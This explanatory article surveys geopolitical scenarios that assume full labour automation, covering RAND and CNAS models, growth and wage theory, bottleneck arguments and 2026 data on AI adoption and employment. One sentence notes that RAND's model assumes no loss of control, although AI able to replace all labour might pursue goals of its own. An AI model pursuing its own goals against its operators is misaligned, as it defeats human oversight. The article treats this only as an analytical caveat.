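# Geopolitical AI scenarios that assume full labour automation, and why national-security analysts return to them

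## What does it mean to assume full labour automation?

Geopolitical AI scenarios are detailed accounts of how states might compete over artificial intelligence that equals or surpasses human beings. Many of them assume that machines can do all the work, so what a country produces no longer depends on how many people it has. Today, a bloc with 500 million workers would normally build more ships, shells and power stations than a rival with 50 million. But if AI systems design the ships and run the supply chains, robots do the welding, and other robots build the robots, output depends on chips, energy and machines. The smaller bloc will then outproduce the larger one if it has twice as much of each. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, concludes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a small country whose industry runs itself could out-gun a far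 larger one that still depends on workers.

These scenarios come from think tanks, AI researchers and AI companies. The think tanks write mainly for governments. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, runs a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI to help decisionmakers prepare for AGI's effects on national security, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) addresses policymakers in the United States and allied countries.

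Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, though some definitions add all economically valuable work. Full labour automation is a broader condition in which machines can do every job, mental and physical, at lower cost than people, so output no longer depends on human work. Compute is the stock of chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. Technological diffusion is the spread of a technology to followers through trade, copying, hiring or theft. Diffusion between the two blocs affects how long the smaller one keeps its lead.

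Economists model full labour automation as perfect substitution, the assumption that AI labour can replace human labour in every use at a fixed rate. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND economic model of two competing blocs, defines a bloc's effective labour as L = H + ηA, where H is human labour, A is the labour of AI agents, and η (eta) is the productivity of an AI agent relative to a person. If η is 2, a smaller bloc with 50 million workers and 400 million agents has the labour of 850 million people, while a larger bloc with 500 million workers and 100 million agents has the labour of 700 million. Each additional agent adds the same amount of labour, however few people there are to work beside it. If every four agents needed a human supervisor, the smaller bloc's population would limit it to using half of its agents.

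### Four conditions that can come apart

Full labour automation involves several claims, and arguments about it go wrong when people treat evidence for one as evidence for another. Mental ability means that AI can do every intellectual task. Physical ability means that AI and robots together can do every task. Cost advantage means that they can do so for less than it costs to employ people. Adoption means that firms and states have made the switch. The definition of full labour automation includes the first three but not adoption. The story of the two blocs also requires adoption, because a government has to buy robots before they can build its ships.

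An AI system that can do most of the thinking in a job may still not replace the worker. In a shipyard welder's job, it might read the drawings, choose the filler metal, plan the order of the seams so that the plates do not warp, and judge the ultrasound scan of the finished joint. Someone or something still has to crawl into a narrow tank and hold a torch steady overhead. Even if a robot could do that, the yard may build only two hulls a year, each different, and the robot and its maintenance may cost more than the welder's wages. If the price fell, the navy's contract might still require a certified human welder, the insurer might want years of test joints, and the yard might lack the money to rebuild its docks around machines.

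Researchers disagree about how far AI's physical ability lags behind its mental ability. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, observed that AI systems still had trouble operating robotic bodies on their own, and that impressive demonstrations often relied on a remote human operator. Binder cites remote operation as evidence that the lag is smaller. Industrial arms have exceeded human precision and force for over half a century, and people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. The machinery can therefore do skilled work under competent control, and an AI that can do every remote job would already have the necessary spatial reasoning and real-time control. This is a good reason to expect capable robots to follow AGI, but not to expect them at the same time. By Binder's own account, the factories and machines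 for automated production do not yet exist, and the economy's overall production would take several years to double.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes technical feasibility from economic feasibility. It describes work in which machines could take over subtasks but full automation would not be worth the cost, because the model is too expensive to develop and people must still interpret its results. Airport baggage screening, which is simple and standardised, is feasible to automate in both senses. By Binder's much more favourable estimate, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks. But this counts only the price of the robot and assumes that it does as much work as a person in each of about 1,000 hours. At a third of human speed, it would need eighteen weeks, even before the cost of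 power, repairs and compute. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a machine may also take over someone's job simply because it is cheap and easy to multiply, without being that person's intellectual equal.

Jobs may persist even where machines can do nearly everything. Machines take over work one task at a time, but a job consists of many tasks, and a person stays in the job as long as any of those tasks still needs a human. Under these assumptions, *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) proves that the share of jobs filled by humans falls to zero as automation approaches completeness, though the fall can come late. If machines can do 99 per cent of tasks and each job consists of twenty tasks drawn at random, about 18 per cent of jobs (1 − 0.99²⁰) still need a person.

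A survey of AI researchers shows why these distinctions matter. In autumn 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked when unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and when they could do the same for every occupation, which the survey called "full automation of labor". Both questions told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The forecasts are three years old, but the 69-year gap matters more here than the dates, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. They suggest, among other possibilities, that respondents considered physical work for occupations but not for tasks, or that they had adoption in mind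 despite the instruction. If either guess is right, specialists confused the conditions even while reading a definition meant to separate them.

### What the word "AGI" already contains

Writers do not agree on which of these conditions AGI covers. Negele and colleagues sort the milestones associated with the term into four families. The narrowest covers only matching people at AI research, while the others cover all science that can be done without a body, all cognitive work, or all work, including physical work. Google DeepMind's definition, by Morris and colleagues (2023), leaves out physical tasks. It also leaves out adoption because, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises, legal, ethical and safety concerns can keep a system out of use without making it less capable. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) goes furthest in separating the ideas. It defines AGI as AI with the cognitive versatility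 and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and "Replacement AI" as AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people, making human labour economically obsolete.

Few geopolitical scenarios define their terms this carefully, and they vary in how strongly they assume full labour automation. Sytsma states the assumption outright, treating AGI in the RAND model as a perfect substitute for human labour. In this limiting case, the supply of workers no longer limits output. Sytsma concedes that economists more often treat technology as a complement to human labour, but defends the assumption by citing common definitions of AGI.

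Those definitions support the assumption of full labour automation less than they appear to. OpenAI's charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves some work to people. If output cannot grow without those remaining tasks, human labour still limits it. Sytsma also quotes the economists Korinek and Suh for AI that can perform "all tasks that humans can perform". Yet the introduction to their paper, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), describes AGI as AI that can perform all cognitive tasks, and the paper covers physical tasks in a separate extension. Extending the argument from office work to shipbuilding therefore takes more than a definition of AGI. Sytsma assumes less about adoption than the phrase "perfect substitution" suggests. The model assumes that AI can do the work, but its deployment grows over time and is sometimes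 limited by a shortage of hardware.

By contrast, RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke et al., 2025), which describes eight futures, defines AGI as AI "capable of performing any intellectual task that humans can perform", and assumes from the start that it is possible and will be transformative. The definition itself therefore assumes that machines could do the work of a programmer or a staff officer, but it does not cover physical work such as welding. Adoption is a separate assumption, made only in particular scenarios. In a future that favours the United States, American firms, universities and agencies integrate AGI rapidly, and the report lists this among the assumptions that could fail.

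They are less careful with the 2023 survey, citing 2047 as the date by which experts see even odds of "machines automating all human tasks". The researchers had estimated when machines could do the tasks, but a reader could easily take this wording to mean that machines will be doing them by then.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) leaves open whether AGI would automate all labour. It supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and defines it loosely as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. A state that has AGI must still find valuable tasks that the technology can do, do them at a competitive cost and use the results. CNAS warns that converting capability into power in this way could sometimes prove unworkable. The paper's assumptions are therefore compatible with shipyards still employing many human welders.

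### Scenario, forecast and stipulation

CNAS starts from a stipulation, a claim that an analyst accepts for the sake of argument without judging whether it is true. A forecast gives a probability or a date, as Grace and colleagues do with 2047. A scenario describes one possible future in enough detail to test plans against it, and its writers need not think it the most likely one. Pavel and colleagues say that their eight futures are not predictions and that they prioritised impact over probability when choosing them.

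A scenario with an unlikely premise can still be worth writing. Pavel and colleagues argue that even a small chance of a catastrophic outcome can call for a response from policymakers. If a government sees a one-in-twenty chance that full labour automation will arrive within fifteen years, and thinks it would lose its independence if caught unprepared, a few analysts' salaries are a small expense. Readers can also doubt the premise and still examine what would follow from it. Sytsma invites readers who find AGI implausible to treat the results this way, as scenario analysis. A government still needs probabilities to decide how much to spend and which of many unlikely futures to prepare for, and scenarios do not provide them.

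A scenario's conclusion can also fail to follow from its assumption. If an analyst gives the smaller bloc full automation and the larger bloc none, and finds that the smaller bloc wins, the result comes from the unequal starting point. The analyst still has to explain why the larger bloc could not buy, copy or steal the same machines. The reasoning can also fail when the evidence concerns one condition and the conclusion needs another. For example, high scores on mathematics and coding tests are evidence of mental ability, but much weaker evidence of how many ships a navy can launch.

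Another danger is that a result may hold only if the premise is exactly true. Sytsma checks for this by reworking the model with AI as an imperfect substitute for people. A lasting economic lead remains possible, but extra AI deployment widens the income gap less where human labour still matters. The model also assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators intend, with no misuse and no loss of control. Sytsma does not test this assumption, but acknowledges that systems powerful enough to replace all human labour may also be able to pursue goals of their own. A planner who adopts the model's premise of full automation also adopts this assumption, which is hardest to accept if AI can replace all human labour.

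## What happens to growth and wages when machines can do all the work?

Countries can build machines much faster than they can raise and train people, and this limits how fast their economies grow. If a workshop has ten machinists and ten lathes, an eleventh lathe adds little, because nobody is free to run it. Economists call capital and labour complements when plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. As long as they are complements, lasting growth requires people to get more out of each hour of work. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put that improvement at about 2 per cent a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution.

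Full automation removes the limit, because the eleventh lathe can run itself. In the simplest version of the argument, a country's yearly output is

Y = AK + BL

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what each machine and each worker produces in a year. Because the two terms are added together, twice as many machines produce twice as much, even if the population stays the same. If we measure output in machines, A is "how many machines a machine can build per year", as Trammell and Korinek put it.

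Suppose, for illustration, that each machine produces output worth half a machine each year, the country reinvests 40 per cent of its output, and a tenth of the machines wear out annually. Reinvestment adds 20 per cent to the stock of machines (0.4 × 0.5) and wear removes 10 per cent, so the stock grows by 10 per cent a year and doubles about every seven years, without any new workers or inventions. If the machines also get better at building machines, output per machine (A) rises and growth becomes superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate increases.

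The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, is BL/(AK + BL), where BL is workers' output and AK is machines' output. Suppose workers initially produce 60 units and machines 40. If machine output grows by 10 per cent a year and workers' output stays the same, machines produce about 700 units after thirty years. The labour share falls from 60 per cent to 8 per cent, but workers still earn as much as before, in an economy more than seven times as large.

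Whether pay falls depends on what it costs to replace a worker. Suppose a warehouse packer earns $20 an hour, and the compute and robot time needed to do the same job cost $5. No employer would then pay a packer more than $5, and if the cost of the machines fell to $3, so would the most a packer could earn. The limit could also rise. If drug companies bid up the price of the same chips until replacing the packer cost $30, the warehouse would be better off paying the packer $20 again.

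### Where wages end up

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) develops a theory of the long-run economy under full automation from two premises. The first is that a finite amount of compute can do any kind of work, including physical work if we count the energy the machines need. The second is that the world's compute keeps growing without bound.

Restrepo then asks which work an economy needs to keep growing. Bottleneck work must expand along with the economy, or else its value rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, delivering goods and maintaining national security. People may value accessory work, which Restrepo calls supplementary, but growth does not require it. Examples are crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

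In the long run, machines do every kind of bottleneck work, even the kinds people are relatively good at. Suppose machines generated all the electricity and people made all the deliveries. As compute grew, there would be more and more electricity but no more deliveries, so an additional chip would be more valuable driving a van than running a power station. Firms would therefore use compute for deliveries too. Human drivers could keep working, but they would no longer limit the number of deliveries.

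Once machines can do all the work, output grows as fast as compute. A worker's wage approaches the value of the compute needed to replace them, and people who do accessory work earn less than this, because otherwise firms would automate their jobs. Since wages stop rising while output continues to grow, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Labour's share of income could take a long time to approach zero. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations per second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. By those estimates, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. Under the theory, people could keep most of the income until machines have closed much of that gap.

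Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. In the proof, a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce exactly as people did before. Since they could always earn their old wages there, a competitive economy cannot pay them less in total. Individual workers can still lose. The guarantee fails if the zone needs land or energy, because the workers there would have to outbid the automated economy for those resources. Trammell and Korinek find that wages fall towards zero if machines are perfect substitutes for people, natural resources are fixed, and technology improves only the machines.

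### Wages can collapse before automation is complete

Korinek and Suh simulate the route to full automation in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. In their model, automating a task has two opposing effects on wages. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work that still needs people. It also displaces workers, who crowd into the remaining tasks and push wages down. Building more machines helps workers, because the additional capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages therefore depend on how fast tasks are automated relative to how fast machines are built.

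Wages can fall sharply while some jobs still require people. In one example, an economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and its tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Total wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then soon fall by about 85 per cent. By the time machines can do 91 per cent of tasks, so many people are available for the remaining work that an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of capital.

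Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In "business as usual", machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year, and wages rise with it. In the baseline AGI scenario, automation is complete after 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first but collapse before the 20 years are up, and output growth then settles at 18 per cent a year. In the aggressive scenario, automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. The fourth scenario begins with a burst of automation but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages also collapse, but start to recover around the ninth year, once the economy has built enough machines to make human labour scarce again.

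The lengths of the two AGI scenarios come from an estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton in May 2023, so the simulations are not evidence about when automation will arrive. The 18 per cent growth rate also depends heavily on saving. The model's parameters imply that households end up saving 56 per cent of output, because machines offer high returns. Each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, and a tenth of the capital wears out each year, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 18 per cent. With a saving rate of 25 per cent, which is closer to what advanced economies save today, the same equation gives 2.5 per cent.

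A society could also decide to keep some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even after full automation became technically possible.

### Automating production and automating research

Machines can do production work, including making more machines, and research that leads to better ones. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production greatly raises growth and lowers labour's share of income under almost any standard assumptions. The effect of automating research alone is much less certain, because it depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

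One estimate implies that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by only about 26 per cent. Suppose that machines take over research while production still needs people. A 26 per cent improvement in technology then raises output by about 26 per cent, which pays for 26 per cent more research machines. Those machines improve technology by another 8 per cent, and the next round adds less than 3 per cent. Because the gains shrink with each round, the feedback does not produce explosive growth.

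Some industries look more favourable. In semiconductors, a doubling of research effort has come with a roughly thirtyfold improvement in the technology, assuming the industry owed nothing to discoveries made elsewhere. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates for AI software that are lower but still high enough for each round of improvement to be larger than the last. But research may need data that only real economic activity can provide, in which case even a million artificial scientists could run out of data to learn from.

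Even a temporary boost could matter. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. If these virtual researchers worked out how to automate production, growth could continue through the building of more machines even after the feedback faded.

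When machines do both production and research, each speeds up the other. Better technology raises output, higher output pays for more machines, and those machines do more research. In the standard model that Trammell and Korinek use, growth then accelerates even if ideas quickly get harder to find. Restrepo also considers automated science but finds no growth explosion. The results differ largely because Restrepo assumes that compute grows at a constant percentage rate, whereas Trammell and Korinek let a growing economy build machines faster and faster.

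### The bottleneck objection

Many economists expect much slower growth than these models suggest. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to AI researchers expecting AGI while most economists do not. But some economists take AGI seriously and still expect growth to rise slowly.

In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) considers what would happen if machines could do every task. He thinks growth could well accelerate, but that it would be delayed by "weak links", the tasks that hold back output until machines can do them too. People today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people in the 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones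 concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

There is some historical evidence that automation raises growth. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that the productivity of capital at individual tasks in the United States has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Automation therefore raises growth by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. A Princeton summary (2026) attributes around half of past growth to automation. Yet American growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year for 150 years, so a great deal of automation can happen without growth accelerating.

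The forecasts that follow from this view vary widely. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites a forecast from Jones and Tonetti's paper that output will be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that an explosion may be detectable after 2100. In their fastest scenario, machines everywhere improve at the pace of computer chips and growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 per cent because it expects automation to come sooner.

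Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reply that partial automation could still raise output enormously. In their model, tasks are complements and automated tasks can be done in unlimited quantities. If a fraction f of tasks still needs people, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly one task substitutes for another. The table uses ρ = −2, a fairly pessimistic value, and spreads the increase evenly over ten or forty years.

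| Tasks that still need people | Output compared with before | Yearly growth over 10 years | Yearly growth over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 times | 2% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 2.8 times | 11% | 3% |
| 25% | 8 times | 23% | 5% |
| 10% | 32 times | 41% | 9% |
| 1% | 1,000 times | 100% | 19% |

These figures are compatible with much of what Jones says, since the first tenth of tasks adds little and most of the increase comes near the end. But the objection also depends on how fast automation happens. If machines took over 90 per cent of tasks within a decade, the remaining 10 per cent would not prevent extraordinary growth during that decade. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

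The table makes two generous assumptions: that machine output on the automated tasks is unlimited, although chips and robots take time to build, and that people can move freely into the remaining work. If machines took over 90 per cent of tasks and nobody could switch, output in the same model would rise threefold instead of thirty-twofold. Many accountants would not become pipefitters within ten years, so the objection is stronger than Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation suggests.

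Some writers doubt that the last tasks will ever be automated. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies human checking of AI work as the final weak link, and argues that it would prevent a singularity even if machines did 99 per cent of the work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour persists if no amount of compute can automate some essential physical task. Both papers reject the premise of full automation, but neither shows that growth would stay slow if the premise were true. The last row of the table suggests that growth could at first be very rapid even if humans still had to do 1 per cent of the work.

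### Scarce materials and regulation

Land and minerals could limit growth even if machines did all the work. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals to their model and hold general technology constant, output eventually stagnates and wages end up at the same level as the return on capital. Trammell and Korinek let technology keep improving, and find that if natural resources receive 5 per cent of income, each percentage point of technological progress supports 20 points of growth. They also note that humanity uses energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth. Physical scarcity must stop growth eventually, but these figures suggest there is room for a long expansion first. Growth could still be delayed for shorter periods while companies open mines and build power stations.

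Governments might also choose to stop automation. Erdil and Besiroglu think governments could restrict large training runs, require human supervision in hospitals and courts, or limit the data that developers may use. But such rules would hold growth down for decades only if most of the world kept them in place. Britain banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and by the 1840s the government had given up. Military rivalry would make restraint even harder, since each government would worry that others were cheating.

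Erdil and Besiroglu consider each of these obstacles unlikely to prevent explosive growth, which they define as 30 per cent a year. But they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even. They acknowledge that the prediction applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

### RAND's Agent World and Tool World

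RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares AI that helps workers with AI that replaces them, by simulating an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 under two scenarios. In Tool World, AI makes human researchers more productive but cannot work alone. In Agent World, AI can do any job in production or research, and a country with more compute can run more agents. Sytsma treats agents as perfect substitutes for people and assumes that each is worth between one and ten human workers.

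Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The economy grew by an average of 1.8 per cent a year without further AI and 2.0 per cent in Tool World. In Agent World, average annual growth was 5.8 per cent and the median was 4.6 per cent. By 2045, Agent World's output was on average about 3.6 times Tool World's.

This last figure overstates the usual difference because a few runs in which the economy grew explosively pull up the average. At the median growth rates, Agent World ends up only about two-thirds larger than Tool World. In about 2 per cent of runs it ends up smaller, because compute is scarce and the agents are inefficient. The results depend most on how much compute it takes to run an agent, which Sytsma varies by a factor of a thousand, and on how much of its output the country invests in compute. How good an agent is at production work matters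 less.

Sytsma defines Tool World as an economy limited by the size of its population and removes that limit in Agent World, so it is hardly surprising that Agent World usually grows faster. The simulations are more useful for showing how large the difference might be, and that it need not be explosive. Agents that substitute perfectly for human workers do not produce growth of 18 or 30 per cent if they are expensive to run.

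The model also suggests that partial automation brings only part of the benefit. Growth barely improves when agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but when they make up at least 90 per cent, the economy is growing more than 25 percentage points faster than in Tool World by 2045. Cheap compute puts more agents in factories as well as laboratories, so replacing the last human researchers may not be what causes the jump.

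Sytsma then estimates that for a government to choose Tool World anyway, its safety and other benefits over the twenty years would need to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, with the lower figure for a government that strongly dislikes risk. That is a small amount compared with the losses from a catastrophe. But the gain from speed is also large. If agents can start to multiply themselves one year earlier, the benefit is worth about 60 per cent of a year's GDP in the median run. The model covers a single economy, so neither figure includes what a country would lose by choosing Tool World while a rival chooses Agent World.

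## How close is the world to full labour automation?

The American economy of December 2026 looks much more like Sytsma's Tool World than Agent World. AI can do a great deal of intellectual work that only people could do two years ago, but robots lag well behind, and most firms that use AI employ about as many people as before. Full automation would require AI to do 100 per cent of the work, with nobody working alongside it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much work involved AI in mid-2026. AI had reached tasks making up 14 per cent of the economy's work, and people used it about a tenth of the times those tasks came up, which works out to about 1.4 per cent of all work. The estimate is conservative, since it leaves out tasks on which people use AI only occasionally and relies partly on data from late 2025.

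### Mental ability

AI agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. AI does a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies, and Binder reports that researchers there have largely stopped writing their own code. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

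Specialists expected mathematics to take much longer. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, and a 50% chance that it could solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis or another Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. The researchers therefore expected the wiring to come first, but such a proof arrived within about three years. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, more respondents chose jobs in computing and mathematics than in any other field.

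These successes do not show that AI can do every intellectual task. A computer can check a proof or test a program, but there is no quick test for a negotiating strategy or a plan to reorganise a hospital. Binder, who expects AGI to transform the economy, wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to AGI. He had tried and failed to automate his own job as a researcher, and he compared an AI agent running a small shop to a child with a lemonade stand.

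The testing organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. In April 2026 the best model could complete tasks of an hour and a half with 80 per cent success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert surveyed expected this to reach 3 hours and 24 minutes by the end of the year. METR recorded 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Progress on this measure has been faster than experts expected, but models still fail about one in five tasks of that length, so an employer would need someone to catch the failures.

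### Physical ability and the price of robots

Binder writes that in mid-2026, language models could direct robot arms and fly drones. Developers had also trained robots on recordings of people operating machines by remote control, and these robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. This is real progress, but robots are still far from being able to wire a house or weld inside a ship's tank.

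Split-hook prostheses give some support to Binder's view that robots mainly lack a competent controller. The hooks have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, yet people who wear them can farm and weld, so a clever enough controller does not need a perfect hand. Factories also would not have to keep a layout that suits people. They could mount a tool directly on a robot's arm instead of building a robot that can grip the tool and pull its trigger.

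The hardware is already fairly cheap. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. Binder's estimate that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks comes from dividing its price by the wages it saves:

weeks to pay back = price ÷ (hourly wage × hours worked per week × speed relative to a person)

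At Binder's wage of $30 an hour, a robot that worked only a 40-hour week at a third of human speed would take 75 weeks to pay for itself, which many factories would still accept. If it also cost ten times as much, it would take more than fourteen years, which is too long to justify buying it. These figures leave out running costs, but they suggest that price will not delay adoption for long once robots can do the work. They are much weaker evidence about when that will be, because the formula assumes a robot that can replace a worker.

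Manufacturers would then have to build the robots. In Binder's model, production rises from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years of AGI. Forty million robots working around the clock at human speed would put in as many hours as the entire American labour force, about 167 million people, working 40 hours a week.

Many economists expect a longer delay. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), economists who expected modest growth from powerful AI most often cited slow and uneven diffusion. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to produce a measurable gain in productivity. The economists also pointed to shortages of energy and chips, and to the time it takes to build data centres.

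Binder replies that slow diffusion would only postpone the transformation, and that a few more years make little difference to the forecast when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Binder also argues that firms would adopt AGI workers more easily than they adopted electricity, because a firm could instruct an AGI worker as it would a skilled new employee. This argument is persuasive for work done at a computer but less so for factories, since electricity generation would take about four years to double in Binder's own model. A few years could also matter a great deal in a geopolitical scenario, where the question is often which of two rivals automates first.

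### Cost and adoption

Binder finds that AI is typically far cheaper than a person for the intellectual tasks it can already do, such as transcription and routine translation. Yet firms have adopted AI unevenly, and surveys differ widely on how far it has spread.

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports Bureau figures showing that the share answering yes rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. AI use is more common among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates a recent average of 40.7 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1 per cent for those with five to nine.

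Comparisons with earlier years are difficult because the Bureau has changed the wording of its question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and about 10 per cent of firms said yes. It then asked about AI in any business function, and the share rose sharply. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the question has referred to "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. Willison points out that nobody yet knows how the new name will affect the answers.

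Other sources give higher figures. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Gallup reported in November 2026 that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 per cent used it daily. A firm counts as an adopter whether AI drafts one email or runs the accounts department, so these percentages are a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over.

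The effects on employment are a better guide, and so far they are small. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7 per cent of businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, while 2.3 per cent reported an increase and 2.0 per cent a decrease (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Nine in ten of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years.

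Job losses are easier to find in particular occupations. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 that companies attributed to AI. That is about one layoff for every 800 people in the labour force, and a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the layoffs with 319,000 construction jobs building data centres.

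Layoffs may account for only some of the jobs young workers have lost, because firms can also stop hiring. Karger and colleagues describe research that found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI. A study of Danish workers found a similar fall, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something other than AI may explain part of it.

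AI may cause more layoffs in the next recession. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that, according to Goldman Sachs, firms have historically delayed layoffs from automation until downturns. If they do so again, employment figures from a growing economy will understate how many jobs AI could already do.

### From more code to more software

AI has gone furthest in software, but even there, much of the gain from doing tasks faster can be lost before it raises output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, before the newer tools had spread, and compared how their output changed.

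Developers who used every kind of AI coding tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about seventeen times as many lines of code. They made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases (finished versions that others can install). More new apps appeared in the main app stores, but people did not use new apps more than before.

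Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the work that people still do. Someone has to review the code, decide whether to accept it and prepare the release, and reviewers don't have ten times as many hours when there is ten times as much code. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up very poorly for a shortage of the other. This is slightly lower than the value used in the previous section's table. If it held for the whole economy, automating 90 per cent of tasks would raise output about 22-fold instead of 32-fold.

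That is a large extrapolation from one industry. The data come mostly from public projects and leave out the software that companies write for their own use. They also capture little about quality, so a 30 per cent rise in releases might understate the improvement. The human bottleneck could also shrink, since AI can learn to review code, not only write it. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can clear such bottlenecks as long as the work does not depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

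US national figures show no sign yet of full labour automation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, which is close to the long-run average. Employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of national income in the third quarter, according to the International Business Times, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Theory predicts that labour's share will fall as automation spreads, but the share has been falling since about 1980, long before AI could have caused it.

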